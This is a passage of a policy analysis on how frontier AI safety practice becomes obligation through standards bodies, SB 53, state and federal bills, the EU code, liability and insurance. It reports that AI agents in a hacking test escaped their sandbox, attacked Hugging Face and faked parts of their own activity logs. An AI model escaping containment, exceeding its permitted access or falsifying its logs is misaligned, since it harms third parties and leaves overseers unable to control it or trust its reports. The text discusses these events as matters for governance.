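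The 100 and the 2% are guesses, but writing them down lets a biologist or an intelligence agency say which one is wrong. A developer could fairly object that a calculation based on guesses only looks scientific. Aviation can use numerical limits because it has decades of flight records, and no such record exists for AI-assisted attacks. But a developer that decides 5% is acceptable has made the same guesses without writing them down.

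Ziosi and colleagues compared documents and did not examine actual practice. Several of them also work for organisations with a stake in standards, including Canada's national standards body, so they might be expected to favour standards. But they acknowledge that the standards are abstract, predate frontier AI and change too slowly to keep up with it.

### Whether formal bodies are too slow for frontier AI

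The obvious argument against formal bodies is that they are slow. More than five years passed between the creation of JTC 21 and the day its first AI Act standard took legal effect, and ChatGPT didn't exist when the committee first met. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic has revised its safety policy eight times in under three years. A threshold that a committee agreed on in 2023 would now describe models that nobody uses.

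Defenders of formal standards can answer that speed matters only for the parts that go out of date. The definition of an incident, the qualifications of an auditor and the duties of a board change slowly. A formal standard could fix these and leave the tests and thresholds to a shorter document that a smaller group updates every few months. ISO also has document types that are easier to approve, such as the Publicly Available Specification, which needs only a simple majority of the committee.

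This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves a lot out of the formal standard. The parts that change slowly are mostly processes, and ISO/IEC 42001 is already a process standard. Whoever writes the shorter document would still set the tests and thresholds, which determine whether a model goes on sale. If developers write it, certification to the formal standard would mainly show that they followed their own rules.

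Openness is supposed to be the main advantage of formal bodies over consortia. Experts from universities, charities and small companies can apply to join JTC 21 through their national bodies, and ANEC, which represents European consumers, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Outsiders have no comparable rights in the Frontier Model Forum. In practice, though, most of the people who can attend standards meetings for years are paid by their employers to do so. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the work on AI standards is.

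Standards are also harder for the public to read because standards bodies sell them. A journalist can read a frontier safety framework for free but has to buy a copy of ISO/IEC 42001. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required free access to some harmonised standards on toy safety, since they form part of EU law.

ISO's international reach is harder to match. China's national body votes there on the same terms as the American one. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments are also supposed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, so an ISO standard can end up in the laws of countries that had no part in writing it. But a quarter of the votes can block a draft, and a standard that the United States and China both accept may not require much of either country's companies.

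Formal bodies also offer some protection from competition law, which limits what the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI can do. Simcoe notes that a 2004 US law protects registered standards organisations from triple damages in antitrust cases. The law doesn't protect participating companies in this way, but rivals who agree on a test in an open committee, with their objections on record, are easier to defend than three who agree in private.

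Speed would matter less if the committee had a good existing practice to copy, as the IETF did with robots.txt. Frontier developers have no comparably settled practice for deciding when a model is too dangerous. If METR and Anthropic couldn't agree on whether a company had crossed a threshold, a committee of 30 countries would be unlikely to reach agreement.

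## How law, liability and purchasing turn practice into obligation

Legislators can require each developer to write its own safety framework and penalise it for breaking that framework, without waiting for a committee to agree on when a model is too dangerous. California did this in 2025. Writing an existing industry practice into law, regulation or an official code is called codification. Judges, insurers and large customers can also oblige developers to follow a practice without a new statute.

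### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) states that the major developers had already voluntarily made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them were reporting enough to protect the public.

The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each of these large developers must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics and then comply with it.

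Most of the ten topics match elements that METR found in the voluntary frameworks, such as capability thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and internal oversight. But the law doesn't require a developer to name conditions for halting development or deployment, conditions that several companies had also left out of their frameworks. It only requires the developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

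One of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't specify a particular standard, so a developer could cite ISO/IEC 42001 or the Frontier Model Forum's reports, or explain why it follows neither.

Several other duties make frameworks and system cards harder to neglect:

- A large developer must summarise its risk assessments, and any part outsiders played in them, no later than the day it releases a model. A system card can contain the summary.
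- If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, though there is an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

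SpaceXAI's six-day delay in publishing its Grok 4.5 system card could have violated the deadline for such cards, unless the company had already published the required information elsewhere. California isn't known to have acted on the delay.

Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Legislators cut it from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. OpenAI's outside testing of GPT-5 cost an estimated amount close to $1 million. A developer could save money by skipping a promised test that costs more than the fine, even if it were certain to be caught, unless a court counted several violations. The fine matters mainly because of the publicity and legal trouble that would come with it.

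### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied most of California's design.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final version signed | September 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits begin in January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

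New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version reduced the penalties from $10 million and $30 million and adopted California's revenue threshold. It also lost an audit requirement after negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York went beyond California in one respect, by giving a new office in its financial regulator the power to write rules.

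The audit requirement survived in Illinois. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer substantially complied with its framework, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. NYU Stern notes that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the lobbying against the bill. Both already paid for outside evaluations, so a requirement that also applied to their rivals would cost them relatively little.

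Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national framework. A developer is unlikely to write a different safety policy for each state, so it tends to follow the strictest rule on each point everywhere. By 2028, a California company that sells in Illinois will need an audit that California doesn't require.

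### The first year of enforcement

The first alleged violation of SB 53 came within six weeks. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk, and a watchdog argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI said those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and told Fortune it was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode, complained that OpenAI seemed to be arguing that its own "criteria was ambiguous", according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). No resulting fine is publicly known.

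A much more serious incident fell outside the law's reporting rules. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

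SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
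4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind could have applied. One could reasonably argue that it did, because the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But METR did not publish its account of the agents' behaviour until after the hearing, and officials could still have doubted that the deception raised the risk of a catastrophe.

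Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim, and nobody can know how companies would have behaved under SB 1047. But OpenAI, whose leaders opposed that bill, has since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

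### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Until harmonised standards exist, developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and more than a thousand companies, researchers and other participants contributed.

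The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter takes its basic structure from the companies' frontier frameworks, but it requires more than SB 53 does. Signatories must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must define in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within those limits. They must also generally bring in independent evaluators. The code requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within days, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might have to be reported in Europe, although it wasn't in California.

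By August 2025 the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying other parts of the code were harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing the code simplifies a company's dealings with the Commission, which has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code and may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but has to show by other means that it does, and can expect more requests for information. Signing carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard, which brings a presumption of conformity.

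Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. For a large company, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, as under the Act's labelling rules. At a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion, compared with California's $1 million. Meta's refusal to sign therefore doesn't free it from the main obligations, as refusing to sign a purely voluntary pledge would.

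### Whether the law rewards vague policies

If a company can be fined for breaking its own policy, its lawyers have a reason to word the policy vaguely. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late, and a lapse like that could now bring a fine of up to $1 million. The same delay would not violate the policy of a competitor that had promised only to test "regularly".

Some evidence from frameworks revised since 2025 fits this worry. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Separating the two may limit which of Anthropic's promises the state can enforce. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on a reading of its own framework that critics found convenient.

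But the law probably wasn't the main cause. Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because of competition, and vague phrases were common in frameworks before anyone could be fined for violating a framework. Some revisions also made policies more demanding. In July 2026, for instance, Anthropic committed to disclosing when it has redacted something, which resembles SB 53's rule on redactions. The law may have affected the wording, but its effect is hard to separate from the other pressures on these companies.

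Defenders of this kind of law argue, among other things, that it can set minimum contents for developers' safety frameworks. SB 53 does this weakly, because a developer must describe its approach to each topic but can choose an undemanding one. The European code does it better by requiring companies to define acceptable risk and stay within it.

Another option is to require audits, as Illinois will. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised. However, NYU Stern points out that the Illinois audits check companies against their own standards, so a vague promise leaves the auditor little to check. Unless those standards must meet minimum requirements for their contents, audits might even encourage companies to make vague promises, since precise ones would be riskier.

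The third reply is disclosure. A company that weakens its framework has to publicly explain why within 30 days, and researchers can compare its wording with its rivals'. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 on similar grounds. It argues that companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state should let them design their own practices while it checks their claims and uses the evidence to write better rules later. This works only if companies disclose enough for their claims to be checked. The paper lists serious incidents among the subjects on which California needs more information, and treats the level of detail in frameworks as something the state still has to decide.

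Minimum contents are the best of the three remedies, because the other two depend on having a clear promise to check.

### Liability and industry custom

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the storm warnings that had led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that an industry's usual practice is often a good guide to what is reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

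In most negligence cases, American courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. A developer that skipped biological-weapons tests after its main competitors had all adopted them would have trouble defending itself. One that ran the same tests as everyone else would be in a better position, though a court could still find that the whole industry was careless.

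Hand later expressed the comparison as a formula. A precaution is required if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Suppose better monitoring of an AI test costs $200,000 and would prevent a 2% chance of $50 million in damage. Then *P* × *L* is $1 million, and leaving out the monitoring is negligent even if no other developer has it. Nobody has good figures for *P* in AI, so courts are likely to rely more on custom than they would in a shipping case.

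California has written a similar rule for audits into law. Under SB 813, a developer can hire a state-approved verifier. If someone later sues over harm caused by AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), so a careful developer gets some benefit in court but not immunity.

#### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The article doesn't mention a claim under SB 53. The court has not decided whether OpenAI broke any law.

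| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI acknowledges this |
| About 700 agents took part | METR's investigation reached the same figure |
| OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control but disclosed only 27 publicly | Alleged in the complaint |
| OpenAI ignored warning signs, and the attack was "entirely foreseeable" | Alleged by the state |
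| OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices | Alleged by the state, while OpenAI says it has been transparent |

The "foreseeable" wording comes from *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). METR's report can't settle what was foreseeable. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but the investigators could examine only 18 days in June and July. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it withheld from a voluntary investigation, so liability may improve verification whether or not the state wins.

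OpenAI's reply to the suit resembles the tug owner's defence. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the state was singling out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that such a defence wouldn't be enough in a negligence case if better isolation was available and affordable. But California's reported claims don't include negligence, so the precedent applies only by analogy. Industry custom could still affect whether a court finds OpenAI's conduct unreasonable, which is part of a nuisance claim. It matters much less to the claim that OpenAI misled people, because a court would compare the company's statements with its own conduct.

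Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, includes a negligence claim (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The case may therefore show more clearly how courts will use industry custom.

The penalties in California depend on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. If it counted a misleading statement separately for each of a million customers, the total could reach billions. The state also wants an order forcing OpenAI to change how it works, which could affect the company more than a small fine would.

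### Insurers and customers

#### What insurers will cover

An insurer can demand a safety practice before it agrees to cover a company, as nuclear insurers do. Some have started doing this for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and connects certification to insurance. Outside auditors test an agent for problems such as data leaks and harmful output, and repeat the technical tests regularly. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, insured its agents this way in early 2026. Armilla, another specialist, offers a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that can pay when an AI tool performs much worse than it did when the insurer assessed it.

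These policies work best for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from a chatbot that gives customers wrong information. Insurers can estimate how often that happens and charge careful companies less. They have no record of catastrophes on which to base similar estimates, and many are withdrawing cover instead of setting conditions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover.

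Frontier developers' insurance coverage is also small compared with the harms their frameworks describe. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks in 2025, less than a third of the damage threshold for a catastrophic event under SB 53. An insurer with so little at stake has limited reason to inspect a developer as closely as the nuclear industry's inspectors examine a reactor.

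#### What customers demand

Governments buy enough AI to affect how developers behave. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain documents, including an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card, from companies that sell them large language models. The instruction was part of a policy against ideological bias, but it made providing such documents, a practice that had spread by imitation, a condition of sale.

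In March 2026, California's governor ordered state agencies to develop certifications in which AI suppliers would attest to their policies against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations, according to AI Law Wiki's *California Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). The order also called for recommendations on excluding contractors that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties (Governor of California, 2026). These terms have little to do with frontier safety, since a company could meet them without testing whether its model helps people make weapons.

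Powerful buyers can also push companies to relax their safety rules. In early 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain, which threatened its business with other contractors. Anthropic challenged this in court.

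Companies mostly ask their suppliers for certificates. Microsoft, for example, requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification from some suppliers whose AI it considers sensitive, so those suppliers must meet a formal standard to sell to it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* predicts that transparency reports and risk assessments will become normal in purchasing, fundraising and acquisitions, and that start-ups will therefore adopt them even when the law doesn't require it. This is plausible for documents, which a buyer's lawyers can put on a checklist, but less plausible for the tests behind them.

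### Federal bills

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI safety. The FRONTIER Act is the bill that relies most directly on existing practice. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it to two committees.

The bill would keep company-written frameworks but set a federal minimum for them. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, frameworks would have to incorporate widely accepted industry practices and meet requirements set by a new official in the Commerce Department. Large developers would need yearly audits. The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time.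 Most penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

Besides checking a company against its own policy, the verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This would make vague wording less useful. But on a simple reading, a model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits would pass even with a 10% chance of causing $900 billion in damage, because the expected loss is only $90 billion. The people who suffer the damage might not be the ones who receive the benefits.

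If a verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to inform the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days, with possible renewals, after a full finding.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, relies much less on industry practice. It would have the Department of Energy run its own tests of advanced models, and developers couldn't release a model without taking part. The tests wouldn't depend on companies' promises, but the department would need staff and methods that are now mostly inside the companies whose models it would test.

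### A floor or a freeze

Writing a practice into law can set a minimum that every company must meet and careful ones can exceed. It can also lock in methods that become outdated before the law can be changed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls required transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

The first year of SB 53 supports that argument for frameworks. Anthropic has strengthened and weakened its policy in several changes since January 2026. The law didn't freeze the policy, but it didn't stop the company from lowering its own standards either. SB 53 requires developers to have a framework that covers certain subjects, but doesn't specify how much safety it must provide.

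The definitions in the statute are more rigid. Legislators wrote the incident rules around deaths, injuries and enormous losses, and the first widely known attack by AI agents didn't qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General update some key definitions, such as which developers the law covers, but the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. Letting an agency revise the details each year would reduce the risk that they stay frozen, but it would also give companies more opportunities to lobby the agency quietly.

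A two-level standard is another way to keep a minimum requirement from becoming the most that companies do. The California State Assembly analysed a proposal for state auditing standards with a compulsory minimum and a higher level reflecting emerging best practice. Companies that reached the higher level could get some credit for it, for example in court or in state contracts.

California now seems more worried that its minimum standards are too low. Recommendations released on 18 November 2026 propose that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, and that outside testing be compulsory during training, development and use. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Most of these proposals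 would require legislation.

The FRONTIER Act could prevent that by barring states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, such as the ones Bonta is using against OpenAI, and set their own purchasing rules. Companies could do more than the federal minimum, but states could not require them to in these areas. The minimum would have to rise quickly enough to replace the new requirements that California, New York and Illinois could no longer try.
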